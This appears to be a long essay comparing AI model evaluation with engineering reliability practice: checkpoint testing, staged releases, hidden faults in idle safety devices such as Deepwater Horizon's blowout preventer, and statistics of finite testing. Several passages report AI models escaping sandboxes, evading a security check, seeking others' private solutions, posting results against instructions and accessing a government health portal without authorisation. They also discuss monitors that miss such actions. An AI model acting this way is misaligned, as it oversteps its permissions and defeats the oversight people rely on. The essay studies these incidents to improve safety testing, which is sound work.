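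Testing only the finished product would not show what the model could do if its safeguards failed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports results from the final checkpoint with safeguards in place, unless it states otherwise. For chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic also tested a "helpful-only" version without those safeguards.

### The choice of checkpoint

Ideally, every test would use the exact version a company is about to release, but some tests take too long for that. Anthropic ran its automated tests on chemical and biological risks on several checkpoints of Mythos Preview, and for each test it reported the highest score any of them reached. This made Anthropic less likely to miss a dangerous ability because one checkpoint was weak.

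Two slower kinds of test used a helpful-only version of an earlier checkpoint. In one, specialists probed the model and compared its help with what other sources and experts could provide. In the other, called an uplift trial, people with some training in biology worked on a dangerous problem on paper with the model's help, and assessors judged the results. Anthropic chose the checkpoint based on the automated scores and what its staff knew about the differences between versions.

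Anthropic applies these results to the final model because the two versions performed comparably on the automated tests. It infers that they had comparable dangerous capabilities, so the specialists' findings about one should hold for the other. Using a helpful-only version makes this more plausible, since late changes in how often the model refuses would not affect the comparison.

The inference depends on whether the automated tests measure the abilities that the specialists were judging. The tests probably do measure knowledge of published research, but the specialists' main reservations were about the model's judgement. They found it weak at new approaches, prone to over-complicating its plans and poor at telling which plans were feasible. Anthropic relied partly on these weaknesses when it concluded that Mythos Preview falls short of its threshold for help with new kinds of biological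 and chemical weapons. If the last part of training had improved the model's judgement, the automated scores might barely have changed.

High scores also make versions harder to compare. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview has reached the top of the scale on many of its most objective tests. If those include the tests used for this comparison, two versions could score nearly the same and still differ on harder work. Abilities also don't all improve together. Mythos Preview is much more capable overall than Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but it did worse than both on a test of evading the safety screening that makers of synthetic DNA apply to orders.

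None of this shows that the two checkpoints differed in any way that mattered. Anthropic could check this by having a few of the same specialists repeat part of their work on the final version. If they noticed no difference, Anthropic would have direct evidence that the earlier findings apply to the final version, which it now has to infer. Evaluation awareness could still distort the results.

### When bad news comes late

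The main objection to relying on tests of the finished system is that they reveal faults when they are hardest to correct. By 1981, the cost of Perkin-Elmer's Hubble contract had risen several-fold, the schedule had slipped and the whole programme was at risk of cancellation. Once the mirror was polished, managers saved money by dropping the final review of its test data and moving the team to other work. A failed test of the complete telescope years later would have been even less welcome to them.

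Late failures can also tempt people to change the standard. The National Research Council records that the Navy's command system failed often during testing, and that the goal of running for a reasonable number of hours without failure was then changed. AI developers also have little time to spare. Late in its evaluation of Mythos Preview, Anthropic discovered oversights that could have led it to underestimate the model's capabilities and rely too much on monitoring the model's written reasoning. Anthropic is not confident that it has found all such problems.

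The difficulty of a late correction depends on the defect. Boeing corrected Starliner's thruster table in the middle of a flight. A new main mirror for Hubble would have been far more expensive, but NASA had a spare, which Eastman Kodak had made and checked by different methods. NASA's investigators had every reason to believe that its shape was right. The agency could have considered using the spare before launch, but it could not replace the mirror afterward, and the telescope's images stayed blurred until astronauts fitted correcting optics in December 1993.

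Engineers can put together and test a rough version of a system long before it is finished, though defenders of the final test are right that the exact final combination cannot be tested earlier. Boeing and United Launch Alliance already had their software running together and only needed to let it continue. An AI developer can connect a half-trained checkpoint to the planned prompt, tools and filters, which could reveal an unfiltered email tool months before release.

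Such rehearsals should leave fewer surprises for the last test. But they still depend on stand-ins, and each later change to the weights, the prompt or a filter makes the rehearsed system less like the real one. A developer that wants slow expert trials on the final version has to stop changing the model and wait for the results, or it will release a version that the experts have not tested.

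## The case for limited use with continued testing

Users do things with a system that its testers never thought of. They type in odd requests, connect it to other software and leave it running for days. A developer can test the finished system thoroughly and still see some of this only after release. People who hold the third view conclude that the first release should be a test too. The developer gives a few users access, watches closely, stays able to withdraw the system and turns each failure into a new test.

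OpenAI is the best-known defender of this view in AI. "There is a limit to what we can learn in a lab," it wrote in *Our approach to AI safety* (2023). It made the point more strongly in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026): "No fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior." In *How we think about safety and alignment*, the company argued that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". That argument depends on AI improving gradually, so that what people learn from using today's model still applies to the next one. Less of it applies if the new model is very different.

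Google's reliability engineers reached a similar conclusion from experience. They had seen so many outages follow new releases that they came to assume any release might contain a bug, according to *Reliable releases and rollbacks* (Hilton, 2017).

### How a staged release works

Engineers call the first small trial a canary, after the birds that miners carried to warn them of gas. Google's *Canarying Releases* describes the procedure for an online service. The engineers decide what to measure, such as the share of requests that fail, and how much worse the new version may do than the old one. They send a small part of the traffic to the new version and leave the rest on the old one for comparison. If the new version does clearly worse, they roll back to the old one and look for the cause. If the two do about equally well, they send more traffic to the new version.

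If a new version fails on 20 per cent of requests and gets 5 per cent of the traffic, its failures make up only 1 per cent of all requests. An increase that small is hard to see in the overall figures, so engineers have to track the two versions separately. They also have to run the trial long enough to cover ordinary use, including busy hours, because many performance faults appear only under heavy load. They need to set the alarm limits carefully too, because loose limits let faults through and strict ones raise so many false alarms that staff may start to ignore them.

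Canary releases catch only some faults. Waze, which makes a navigation app, estimates that they can prevent a quarter of its incidents, according to Google Cloud's *Canary analysis*.

Failures are harder to measure in AI models than in web services. When a web request fails, the server returns an error code that a computer can count, but when a model breaks a rule to finish a task, the result can look like a success. The developer therefore needs people, or another model, to review the steps the model took.

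### A fault that strikes one user in 10,000 each day

Suppose a product has a fault that harms each user with probability 1 in 10,000 per day. The developer notices every case immediately but needs a day to withdraw the product. The expected number of cases per day is the number of users divided by 10,000, and the average wait for the first case, in days, is 10,000 divided by the number of users.

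| Users | Expected cases per day | Average wait for the first case | Expected number harmed before withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 10 days | 1.1 |
| 100,000 | 10 | 2.4 hours | 11 |
| 10 million | 1,000 | 86 seconds | about 1,000 |

In each of these releases, the fault has harmed one person by the time it is first noticed. The rest of the harm happens during the day it takes to react. In a release to 10 million people, the fault is noticed almost immediately, but it harms about 900 times as many people as in a release to 1,000.

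The small group may also miss the fault. The chance that none of the 1,000 users encounters it is about 50 per cent over a week and 5 per cent over 30 days. Developers therefore widen a release in several steps. If the fault escapes notice among 1,000 users, it will probably appear within hours among 100,000, where it would harm about 11 people instead of 1,000.

Delayed harm is harder to handle. If each injury takes 30 days to become visible, the fault will have harmed about four people in the small group, or about 30,000 in the release to 10 million, by the time anyone sees the first case. A developer who widens the release every week could reach everyone before the first warning. Waiting longer between steps would solve this, but the developer has to guess how long injuries might take to appear.

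### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

CrowdStrike sells security software called Falcon, which runs deep inside the operating system of its customers' computers. The company gave new versions to its own staff first, then to early adopters and then to everyone, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. It also sent small files specifying which suspicious behaviour the program should look for. It did not release these files in stages, and they were meant to keep up with attackers.

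At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out one such file, and Windows computers that loaded it crashed. The company withdrew the file 78 minutes later, according to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024). If the developer in the example above had acted that quickly, it would have harmed about 55 of its 10 million users instead of 1,000. But some computers that had already crashed could not stay online long enough to download the correction, so someone had to delete the bad file by hand. It took until 29 July for about 99 per cent of the Windows installations to come back online.

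The fault had been in the program since February. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that one part of the software expected 21 inputs while another supplied only 20. The fault did not show up in 12 automated test cases, a stress test or four earlier releases to customers because the 21st field in all of them contained a wildcard, an instruction to accept anything, so the program never had to read the missing input. One of the July additions required a particular value in that field. When the program tried to read the missing input, it looked beyond the end of its list and crashed. The software that checked new files did not catch the error because it also expected 21 inputs.

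Releasing the file to a small group first would almost certainly have exposed the fault, because computers crashed the next time Windows sent a common type of routine message. CrowdStrike now releases these files to a small group first and then to larger groups, with a waiting period after each. Customers can also choose when and where to accept the files. However, some customers now wait longer for protection against a new kind of attack.

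The case also supports testing before release, because one test with a real value in the 21st field would have found the fault in February. A good record in use can mislead. CrowdStrike lists the earlier trouble-free releases as one reason it trusted the July files, but those releases had never created the condition that caused the crash.

### GPT-2 and releases that cannot be recalled

In 2019, OpenAI used a different kind of staged release for GPT-2, an early language model. It worried that people would misuse the model to produce deceptive or abusive text, so in February it published only a small version, with 124 million weights. Larger versions followed in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion weights, in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) explains that the intervals gave OpenAI time to study the risks and benefits. OpenAI said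 in August that misuse or a partner's findings could still change its plan for the full model.

By November, researchers at Cornell University had found that people rated text from the full GPT-2 model only slightly more credible than text from the previous version (6.91 out of 10 against 6.72). OpenAI's other partners had shown that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" and acknowledged that it could not know of every threat.

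In these stages, OpenAI increased the size of the model rather than the number of users, and it published the weights each time, so it could cancel the next stage but not recall a model it had already released. It also could not stop others from building the same thing. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, several researchers replicated GPT-2 in whole or in part that year, and one announced that he would publish his copy.

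OpenAI later described its caution over GPT-2 as the product of an older view, in which AI would arrive in one sudden leap. Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, its former head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting its history. OpenAI's posts from 2019 partly support him, because they describe small steps with time to learn from each, much as the company recommends now. Brundage also argued that the newer position favours release unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. A staged release doesn't settle how much evidence a developer should have before the first user gets access, so a company could follow every step and still require very little.

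### OpenAI's long-running model

In July 2026, OpenAI described problems that limited use had revealed in an unreleased model. The company had designed the model to work by itself for very long periods. Two months earlier, it had announced that the model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. Some of OpenAI's staff were using the model under monitoring.

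Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. During one task it got out of its sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, and posted its results on a public website. It had been instructed to report them only on an internal channel, though under the task's published rules, participants were to post publicly. On another occasion it tried to obtain other participants' private solutions and evaded a security check that blocked it.

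OpenAI's existing evaluations had not revealed this behaviour. Many safeguards for AI assistants also check one action at a time, but a series of steps that each look acceptable can lead to an outcome no one would have approved.

OpenAI paused access and made several changes:

- It built new evaluations from the incidents.
- It trained the model to remember its instructions better, having found that its models became worse at this during long sessions.
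- It added a monitor that reviews a whole session, can pause it and alerts the user, who decides whether the work should continue.
- It gave users a clearer view of what the model was doing.

OpenAI then recreated a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved and ran them with new safeguards. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and the company judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It restored limited access and reported several weeks later that it had seen no serious circumvention since.

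This is good evidence that a limited trial can reveal what earlier tests missed. It is weaker evidence that the repairs worked, because OpenAI doesn't say how many incidents it found, how many it replayed or what share the safeguards caught. A model may also act differently each time, so a replay could go well by luck. And the new tests cover only known incidents, which may not resemble future ones.

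Supporters of testing before use can also point out that the public posting happened during an internal evaluation of the model's research skill, not during ordinary work by staff. Longer and more realistic safety tests might have found this behaviour earlier. OpenAI now plans to test models over longer sessions, but it decided to do so after the model had misbehaved.

### Whether the repairs reached the cause

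Zvi Mowshowitz, on his blog thezvi, praised OpenAI for pausing the model and publishing the account, but thought it had not addressed the cause of the problem. In his view, the model misbehaved because it put finishing the task above its instructions, not because it forgot them. He argued that better monitoring would catch more of its attempts without making it less inclined to try, and that a more capable model might find workarounds the monitor misses. He warned that a developer who keeps patching the latest problem is "sitting on a time bomb". He also noted that OpenAI did not explain why its earlier system had caught the incidents only after they happened.

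Two people at OpenAI responded publicly to the July account. One, who posts as roon, was encouraged that the company had taken a popular system offline even though this somewhat hindered its own work. The other, Dean Ball, called for careful measurement, monitoring and openness. Both responses are reasonable, but neither addresses the point about the cause.

A better reply is that limited use can reveal a problem before anyone knows how to fix it, and that a monitor can limit the damage while researchers look for a fix. OpenAI's next steps partly fit this description. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), the company said it now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. It had paused some training for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it studied smaller ones.

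However, OpenAI attributed these measures to two later developments. Its models had breached the AI platform Hugging Face during internal testing, and a forthcoming model showed signs of dangerous skill at cyberattacks. That month its chief executive, Sam Altman, told the journalist Alex Heath that unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", as quoted by Mowshowitz. So Mowshowitz seems to have been right that the July repairs left the wider problem unsolved. OpenAI had restored access without dealing with the cause of the problem that the trial had warned it about.

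### When withdrawal comes too late

A staged release protects people only if someone notices the failure and can stop the system quickly. In August, OpenAI told its teams to pause any activity that set off a highest-priority alert unless they could show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. In September, a model in training reached the internet from an environment that should have prevented it. A reviewer acknowledged the alert within three minutes, but the run, which should have stopped automatically, continued, and more than two hours passed before someone stopped it by hand, according to Doan in *Another OpenAI sandbox fails, agentic AI system gains internet access*. OpenAI decided not to resume training that model.

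A developer can take much longer to notice a fault. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government health portal on 18 June 2026, and that the company discovered this only on 11 August. If the developer in the worked example took that long, a release to 100,000 users would harm more than 500 people instead of 11.

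Some harm is also permanent, however quickly the developer reacts. OpenAI soon took down the results its long-running model had posted publicly, but other participants had already seen them, and six successive record-setting entries cited the post. The post described a better way to train a small language model, and its spread harmed no one. If the model had posted stolen medical records or instructions for making a weapon, taking them down would have been too late.

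Limiting use to a smaller group reduces the chances of such harm, but one incident can be just as bad as in a full release. Developers can therefore limit what the system can do as well as who may use it. OpenAI says that if a model's risks became unacceptable, it might test the model in secure settings, restrict it to trusted users, or release tools the model had developed instead of the model itself. That is a large concession to the other two views, because developers can choose such limits in time only if they discover the danger before ordinary use begins.

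### The people in the first group

Critics also object that a staged release turns users into test subjects. Defenders can answer that every release does this, since no developer finds all the faults beforehand, and that a full release does it to everyone at once. But a staged release places more of the risk on the first users. If the faulty product in the worked example had gone to 1,000 users who thought it was finished, they would have been protecting the other 10 million without knowing it.

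Asking for volunteers is fairer, and a company's own staff or early adopters usually understand that they are trying something new. But they are unusual users, who may know the system well, avoid its weak points and forgive odd behaviour that would alarm a newcomer. A trial that finds few problems among them is therefore weaker evidence about everyone else. A developer can reduce this problem by inviting a wider range of volunteers as the trial grows, and by telling them what could go wrong and how to report it.

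None of this protects people who don't use the system. An AI agent with internet access can affect strangers from its first day, even if only a few employees can give it instructions. The Australian officials responsible for the health portal had not volunteered to take part, and OpenAI told their government about the access on 10 September, 12 weeks after it happened.

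## How long faults stay hidden in safety devices that stand idle

Limited use reveals faults only in the parts of a system that people use. A relief valve may stay closed for years, and during that time a valve that has rusted shut looks the same as one that works. Alarms, backup generators and the standpipe valves at One Meridian Plaza have the same problem because they are never used in normal operation.

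Nobody can tell by looking at an idle safety device whether it would work. But an owner who knows roughly how often it breaks down and how often someone tests it can use simple arithmetic to estimate the share of time it spends broken without anyone knowing. That share is also the chance that the device will fail in an emergency at a random moment. Engineers call it the average probability of failure on demand (Lundteigen and Rausand, *Calculation of PFD using RBD*).

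### The formula for a perfect test

Suppose that dangerous faults which give no sign of themselves arise at a steady rate of λ per year. Every T years someone runs a test that finds any such fault, and repairs it at once. At a time t after the test, the probability that the device has failed is 1 − e^(−λt), which is close to λt while λt is small. The probability therefore climbs in almost a straight line, from 0 just after one test to λT just before the next, and its average is half the final value:

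average unavailability ≈ λT / 2

A fault is equally likely to arise at any point between two tests, so on average it stays hidden for half the interval. If the fault rate λ is 0.02 a year, or one fault in 50 years, and the test is yearly, the device is unavailable 1% of the time and would fail in one emergency out of 100. Testing twice as often would halve that risk.

The formula assumes that the device does not wear out and that the emergency does not damage it. The user also has to estimate λ, but a run of passed tests puts only a loose upper limit on it.

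### Faults that the test cannot find

A more serious weakness is the assumption that the test finds everything. The consultancy exida's *Why Proof Test Coverage Is So Important for a SIF* points out that when the test is imperfect, engineers also have to consider how long the device will run before a major overhaul or replacement. Rausand and Lundteigen's *Imperfect Proof-Testing* splits the failure rate into separate rates for faults the test can reveal and faults it can't. Those it can't reveal may stay hidden for the system's whole life unless an emergency or a complete overhaul exposes them.

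The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2014) describes a test of this kind at BP's Texas City refinery. A drum there had an alarm with a float that was supposed to rise with the liquid. Technicians tested the alarm every six months, typically by pushing the float up with a metal rod. When the plant overfilled and exploded in 2005, the alarm did not sound, probably because the float was defective. The rod test had missed the defect because it didn't check whether the liquid would lift the float. The manufacturer's method did check this, by raising the liquid level.

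If a test finds a share c of the faults, and the rest last until someone replaces the device after L years, each group gets its own version of the formula:

average unavailability ≈ cλT / 2 + (1 − c)λL / 2

If the same device, with λ = 0.02 and a yearly test, lasts ten years and the test finds 90 per cent of faults, the detectable faults contribute 0.9 × 0.02 × 1 / 2 = 0.009. The others contribute 0.1 × 0.02 × 10 / 2 = 0.010. The total is 0.019, almost twice the figure for a perfect test. The 10 per cent of faults that the test cannot find cause more than half the risk, because they stay hidden for five years on average instead of six months.

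More frequent testing reduces only the 0.009 that comes from faults the test can find. Even a daily test would leave the device unavailable 0.010 of the time. A test that found 99 per cent of faults would reduce the total to about 0.011 without more frequent testing.

Some common tests have a coverage below 90 per cent. Valve Magazine (2017) puts it at about 70 per cent for a test that only confirms that a valve can move through its full stroke, and possibly much lower if the valve also has to shut tightly. With c at 0.7, the device in the example is unavailable 0.037 of the time, nearly four times the figure that the simple formula gives.

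### The blowout preventer on Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010, oil and gas from the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico exploded on the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon, killing 11 people. A blowout preventer, a stack of valves for sealing the well, stood on the seabed. It included a blind shear ram, a pair of blades that cut through the drill pipe and close off the well. A system called the deadman was supposed to close this ram automatically if the rig lost its power, communication and hydraulic connections to the seabed.

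The deadman had two control pods, blue and yellow, each with two computers, and any one of the four computers was supposed to be able to do the whole job. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found hidden faults in both pods.

Some wires in the blue pod were missing or disconnected. According to Engineering Services' *Deepwater Horizon RBS 8D BOP MUX Control System Report* (2014), written for the Board, this made one of the pod's computers respond as if the rig's power and communications had failed. It connected the pod's 27-volt battery to two pressure sensors, which should happen only in an emergency. By 20 April the battery was too weak to operate the pod's valves.

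In the yellow pod, the valve that starts the ram had two coils, either of which could open it. Someone had wired one of them in reverse. When both coils were on, their magnetic fields cancelled and the valve stayed shut. But a second hidden fault, probably a failing 9-volt battery in the pod, left only one coil with power, so the valve opened.

The ram then closed on a drill pipe that had buckled off-centre, and punctured the pipe without sealing the well. Oil began to flow again minutes after other valves had stopped it. The Board considers this the most likely sequence but cannot prove it. If it is right, better tests of the wiring and batteries would have removed the crew's dependence on a lucky battery failure but would not have prevented the spill, because a deadman with no faults would have closed the same ram on the same bent pipe.

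| Hidden fault | How long it was there | A test that would have shown it |
|---|---|---|
| Blue pod: missing or disconnected wires | Unknown, perhaps since early 2007 or before | Check every wire against the drawings |
| Blue pod: drained 27-volt battery | Draining since at least 8 February 2010, when the preventer went down to the well | Run the deadman from the blue pod alone |
| Yellow pod: reversed coil | Unknown, since nobody could find records of a test | Power both coils at once |
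| Yellow pod: weak 9-volt battery | Unknown, though the battery was only about a year old | Measure the voltage under a realistic load |

The crew tested the ram every week using a low-pressure circuit meant for ordinary drilling, which had its own valve. The deadman used a high-pressure circuit that the weekly tests left out. US rules accepted these tests and did not require anyone to test the deadman. Engineering Services found no evidence that anyone had tested it before or after lowering the preventer to Macondo. A 2003 study for the regulator had warned that if a deadman's sensors, batteries or electronics broke, the first sign would be its "failure to operate when needed".

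Tests that could have found these faults already existed. Cameron, which made the preventer, had a factory procedure that ran the deadman from each of the four computers separately. It cut the power and then the hydraulic pressure, then repeated the test in the opposite order. The blue pod's wiring fault would have set off the deadman too early when the hydraulic pressure was cut first. Cameron and the rig's owner, Transocean, both had instructions to test rebuilt valves by powering the two coils together. Testing each coil separately would have missed the fault, because either coil could open the valve alone.

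A written procedure doesn't guarantee that someone follows it. Paperwork from the blue pod's refurbishment in early 2007 appears to show that the pod passed the factory test. Someone initialled the steps, but the usual signature is missing, and Engineering Services cannot explain the result. Either the test did not go as recorded, or the wires came loose later.

Regular use did not reliably reveal these faults either. Another valve in the yellow pod also had a reversed coil, and the crew needed that valve for normal drilling, yet the daily reports contain no record of trouble with it. Engineering Services suspects that operators could have made it work by pressing the button repeatedly.

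The weak battery could also have passed a simple voltage check, because batteries of this type can show a near-normal voltage when almost empty, as long as nothing draws current from them. Like the generator at One Meridian Plaza, they need to be tested under load.

### Two devices tested as one

After the accident, the United States began to require tests of the deadman, and the industry's standard recommended them. But the U.S. Chemical Safety Board warned in 2014 that a preventer with the same wiring faults could still pass. The new tests ran the whole system at once, and the ram would close if any one of the four computers worked, so three could have failed without the crew noticing. Deepwater Horizon's control system did not let the crew test the computers separately.

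A simplified case shows how much this can reduce protection. Suppose a plant has two independent devices, either of which is enough to protect it, and each has the same λ of 0.02 a year. If someone tests and repairs each device separately once a year, both are broken for about λ²T²/3, or 0.00013, of the time. If instead the yearly test covers only the pair, and passes if either device works, a fault in one device can last for the full ten years, and the plant is unprotected as soon as the other fails. Over those ten years, both devices are broken for about 0.0016 of the time, roughly 12 times as much.

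The plant is still safer than it would be with a single device tested every year. But its owner has paid for two devices and believes both work, and a long series of passed tests will seem to confirm this.

### The cost of testing more often

Some tests can damage the device being tested. Cutting a drill pipe can harm a shear ram's blades, so operators test the ram by closing it on an empty hole, which doesn't test the hardest part of its job. They rely on the maker's tests and calculations for its ability to cut. For most of the drilling at Macondo, the crew used pipe that was too thick for the ram to cut reliably, according to Cameron's published method. At least one senior supervisor knew this, but the weekly tests could not have revealed it. The pipe in the preventer on 20 April, the day of the blowout, was thinner.

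Tests also use up supplies. Engineering Services reports that the industry discouraged tests of the deadman because they drained its batteries, which could not be recharged. Judging by the report's figures, avoiding tests may have wasted more charge than it saved. One complete run uses about 1.5 per cent of a new 27-volt battery's capacity, whereas the wiring fault could have used as much as 80 per cent of the battery's useful capacity on the Macondo well alone.

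Then there is the time a device spends out of service during a test. If the plant keeps running and each test takes the device away for eight hours, the share of time lost is eight hours divided by the test interval. Adding this to the earlier example, with 90 per cent coverage and replacement after ten years, gives these results:

| Test interval | Faults the test can find | Faults it cannot find | Time out for testing | Total unavailability |
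|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 0.009 | 0.010 | 0.001 | 0.020 |
| Four months | 0.003 | 0.010 | 0.003 | 0.016 |
| One month | 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.011 | 0.022 |
| One week | Under 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.048 | 0.058 |

Here the best interval is about four months, and a weekly test would make the device nearly three times as unreliable as a yearly test would. An operator who can test during a planned shutdown, when nobody needs the device, avoids this loss of reliability.

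A technician can also leave behind a new fault, for example by forgetting to reconnect a wire. If one test in 500 does this and the next test finds the mistake, the device is unavailable for a further 0.002 of the time. The time between tests doesn't affect this figure, because more frequent tests cause more mistakes but also find them sooner.

### Limits on hidden failures in aircraft and cars

Aviation regulators try to limit how much safety depends on such tests. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) calls a latent failure significant if it could combine with one or more other failures or events to cause a hazardous or catastrophic result. Under the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), makers of new types of large aircraft must eliminate significant latent failures as far as practical. Where they can't, they must minimise how long the failure stays hidden.

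The rule is stricter when just two failures could together cause a catastrophe and either could stay hidden for more than one flight. The maker must then show three things:

- It would be impractical to make the system tolerate more faults.
- If one hidden failure has already happened, the remaining chance of catastrophe is "remote", meaning that it might happen several times in the life of a whole fleet but is not expected in the life of each aircraft.
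- The probabilities of the hidden failures that could combine with each active failure add up to no more than 1 in 1,000.

The last condition effectively sets a test interval. If a single hidden failure occurs once in a million flight hours, its probability reaches 1 in 1,000 after 1,000 hours, so the aircraft must be checked for it by then. The rule makes any necessary checks mandatory in the aircraft's maintenance. Before 2024, manufacturers and airlines made such inspections as industry practice, and the FAA's rules allowed it to certify an aircraft in which one hidden failure and one further failure could cause a crash.

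The FAA first proposed the 1 in 1,000 limit for every significant latent failure. Garmin, which makes aircraft electronics, objected that this would cover even a failure that was dangerous only in combination with three or four others. Several foreign regulators wanted the wording to match Europe's, which had no general limit, and the FAA moved the figure into its guidance as one way to comply. It also added an exemption for makers who assume in their calculations that the latent failure has already happened. If the system still meets the limits for hazardous and catastrophic failures under that assumption, its safety does not depend on anyone finding the latent failure in time.

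For cars, the international standard ISO 26262 uses a latent fault metric to assess how well a design avoids hidden faults. The metric is the share of the failure rate from faults that are harmless, that the car's own monitoring detects or that the driver would notice. The calculation excludes faults that could directly defeat a safety goal, which a separate metric covers. The target is at least 90 per cent for the most demanding safety class, 80 per cent for the next and 60 per cent for the one below that.

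This suits cars, because owners can't be expected to run proof tests but the electronics can check themselves each time the car starts. But the percentage can mislead. Harmless faults raise it, so a circuit with many harmless parts can score well even if its monitoring is mediocre. And because it is a share, two designs can both score 90 per cent when one has ten times as many hidden faults as the other. The standard therefore also requires an assessment of the remaining risk from random hardware failures that accounts for how often parts fail and how long their faults stay hidden.

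## How much can a finite number of tests show?

The owner of an idle valve needs to know its fault rate to work out how often it will fail in an emergency. Similarly, the developer of a chatbot needs to know how often the chatbot will help someone make a nerve agent. Both have to estimate these rates by running tests, counting the failures and working out which rates are consistent with the result. The calculation is very short if no test fails.

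### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails each test with the same unknown probability p, and the tests are independent, so that one result has no bearing on the next. The system passes one test with probability 1 − p and passes n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. By convention, the upper limit is the value of p at which such a clean run would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

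Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n

By the statistical rule of three, 1,000 tests without a failure put the upper limit on the failure rate at about 0.3 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. If the system is then used a million times a day, a failure rate at that limit would mean 3,000 failures a day. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but nobody can know that from 1,000 tests.

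The "95 per cent confidence" in this limit means that if the true rate were above the limit, a clean run this long would have had at most a 5 per cent chance of occurring. It doesn't mean that the system's rate is 95 per cent likely to be below the limit. That probability also depends on how likely the various rates were before the tests.

One failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n, and a second raises it to about 6.3/n. A team that has seen one failure needs about 1,580 tests in all to bring the limit back to 0.3 per cent. If the team corrects the fault, it has a new system, and strictly speaking the count of tests starts again.

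Testing takes too long to be a practical way to show that failures are very rare. To show that a device fails less than once per billion hours, testers need about three billion hours of operation without a failure, which would take about 340,000 years with one unit or 34 years with 10,000 units.

### Failures that the grader misses

In many tests of AI models, a second model grades each answer as acceptable or not. If this grader misses one failure in five, it reports failures at a rate of only 0.8p. A clean report then shows that 0.8p is below 3/n, so the limit on p rises from 3/n to 3.75/n. After 1,000 clean tests, a system used a million times a day could fail up to 3,750 times a day instead of 3,000. It would take 1,250 clean tests to bring that limit back down to 3,000.

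The developer also has to find out how often the grader misses a failure, usually by testing it on failures that people have already identified. If it catches 40 out of 50, the best estimate is that it misses a fifth of failures, but the true share could be nearly a third.

More tests help only if the grader misses failures at random. If it always overlooks one kind of failure, such as a wrong answer stated confidently, even a million clean reports put no limit on how often that failure occurs.

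### The case against measuring ultra-high reliability

In 1993, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli applied such calculations to aircraft controls and similar systems in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They took a typical requirement, a chance of no more than one in a billion of failing during a ten-hour mission. A system that just meets it fails on average once in ten billion hours. Testers would wait an average of 1.14 million years for the first failure with one unit, or 114 years with 10,000 units tested at once. Butler and Finelli then examined three ways to reduce the testing needed.

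One approach is to correct each bug as it appears and extrapolate from the improvement. In an earlier experiment, fixing the first six bugs had cut a program's failure rate from 98 per cent of inputs to 0.08 per cent. Butler and Finelli fitted a curve to these figures and assumed the trend would continue indefinitely. On that assumption, the program would reach the required reliability after 23 bugs had been fixed, but at ten inputs a second the last bug would take about 340,000 years to appear.

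The second way is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and let them vote. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, two versions fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But programmers tend to make mistakes in the same places. When researchers ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Testing also cannot show that failures are independent in very reliable systems. If joint failures happen once in ten million hours, a test lasting 100 years would probably reveal none, and the testers might conclude that the versions were independent.

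The third way is to test faster than the system runs in use. Butler and Finelli accepted that this can work for systems that receive inputs infrequently. Testing a system that receives one input a day would take only about 16 months at ten inputs a second. Flight controls already receive ten or more inputs a second in normal use, so testing them at that rate saves no time. AI developers can speed up testing by running thousands of copies of a model at once, but a person or another system still has to judge every answer. Butler and Finelli pointed out that judging an answer often takes longer than producing it.

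Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini came to the same conclusion that year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They showed that if a person with no prior knowledge considers all failure rates equally plausible, then after t hours without a failure, the chance of a further s hours without one is t / (t + s). The chance of another t hours is therefore 50 per cent, and after 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of a million more is about 0.1 per cent. Anyone who expects the system to run for the million hours must have had nearly all of that confidence before the test. Littlewood and Strigini also found that good engineering practice, redundancy and combinations of evidence could justify more confidence in a system's reliability, but not enough to validate ultrahigh dependability.

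### Confidence from before the tests

Those who replied mostly accept this arithmetic but dispute how much it matters. Ashmore, of Britain's defence laboratory, argued in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) that software reliability can be measured in at least one meaningful case, though doing so is probably not practical in every case. Much safety equipment also has a modest target, such as working on 999 of 1,000 demands, which 3,000 tests without a failure can support.

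Another reply is that testers usually know something about a system before they test it. Bayesian statistics lets them state how likely they think each failure rate is and then update those beliefs with the test results. But they have to specify their initial beliefs completely, and if the tests produce no failures, an arbitrary detail of those beliefs can determine the conclusion. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako, Strigini and colleagues, 2020) uses conservative Bayesian inference to avoid this.

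The assessor states only what they can defend, for instance that they are 90 per cent confident that the failure rate is no higher than some engineering goal. The method then searches all the sets of beliefs that fit this statement and uses the one that gives the least favourable conclusion. Call the prior confidence θ, the goal ε and the rate the assessor wants to demonstrate p. With no failures, the number of miles or tests needed for 95 per cent confidence is approximately

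n ≈ ln(19 × (1 − θ) / θ) / (p − ε)

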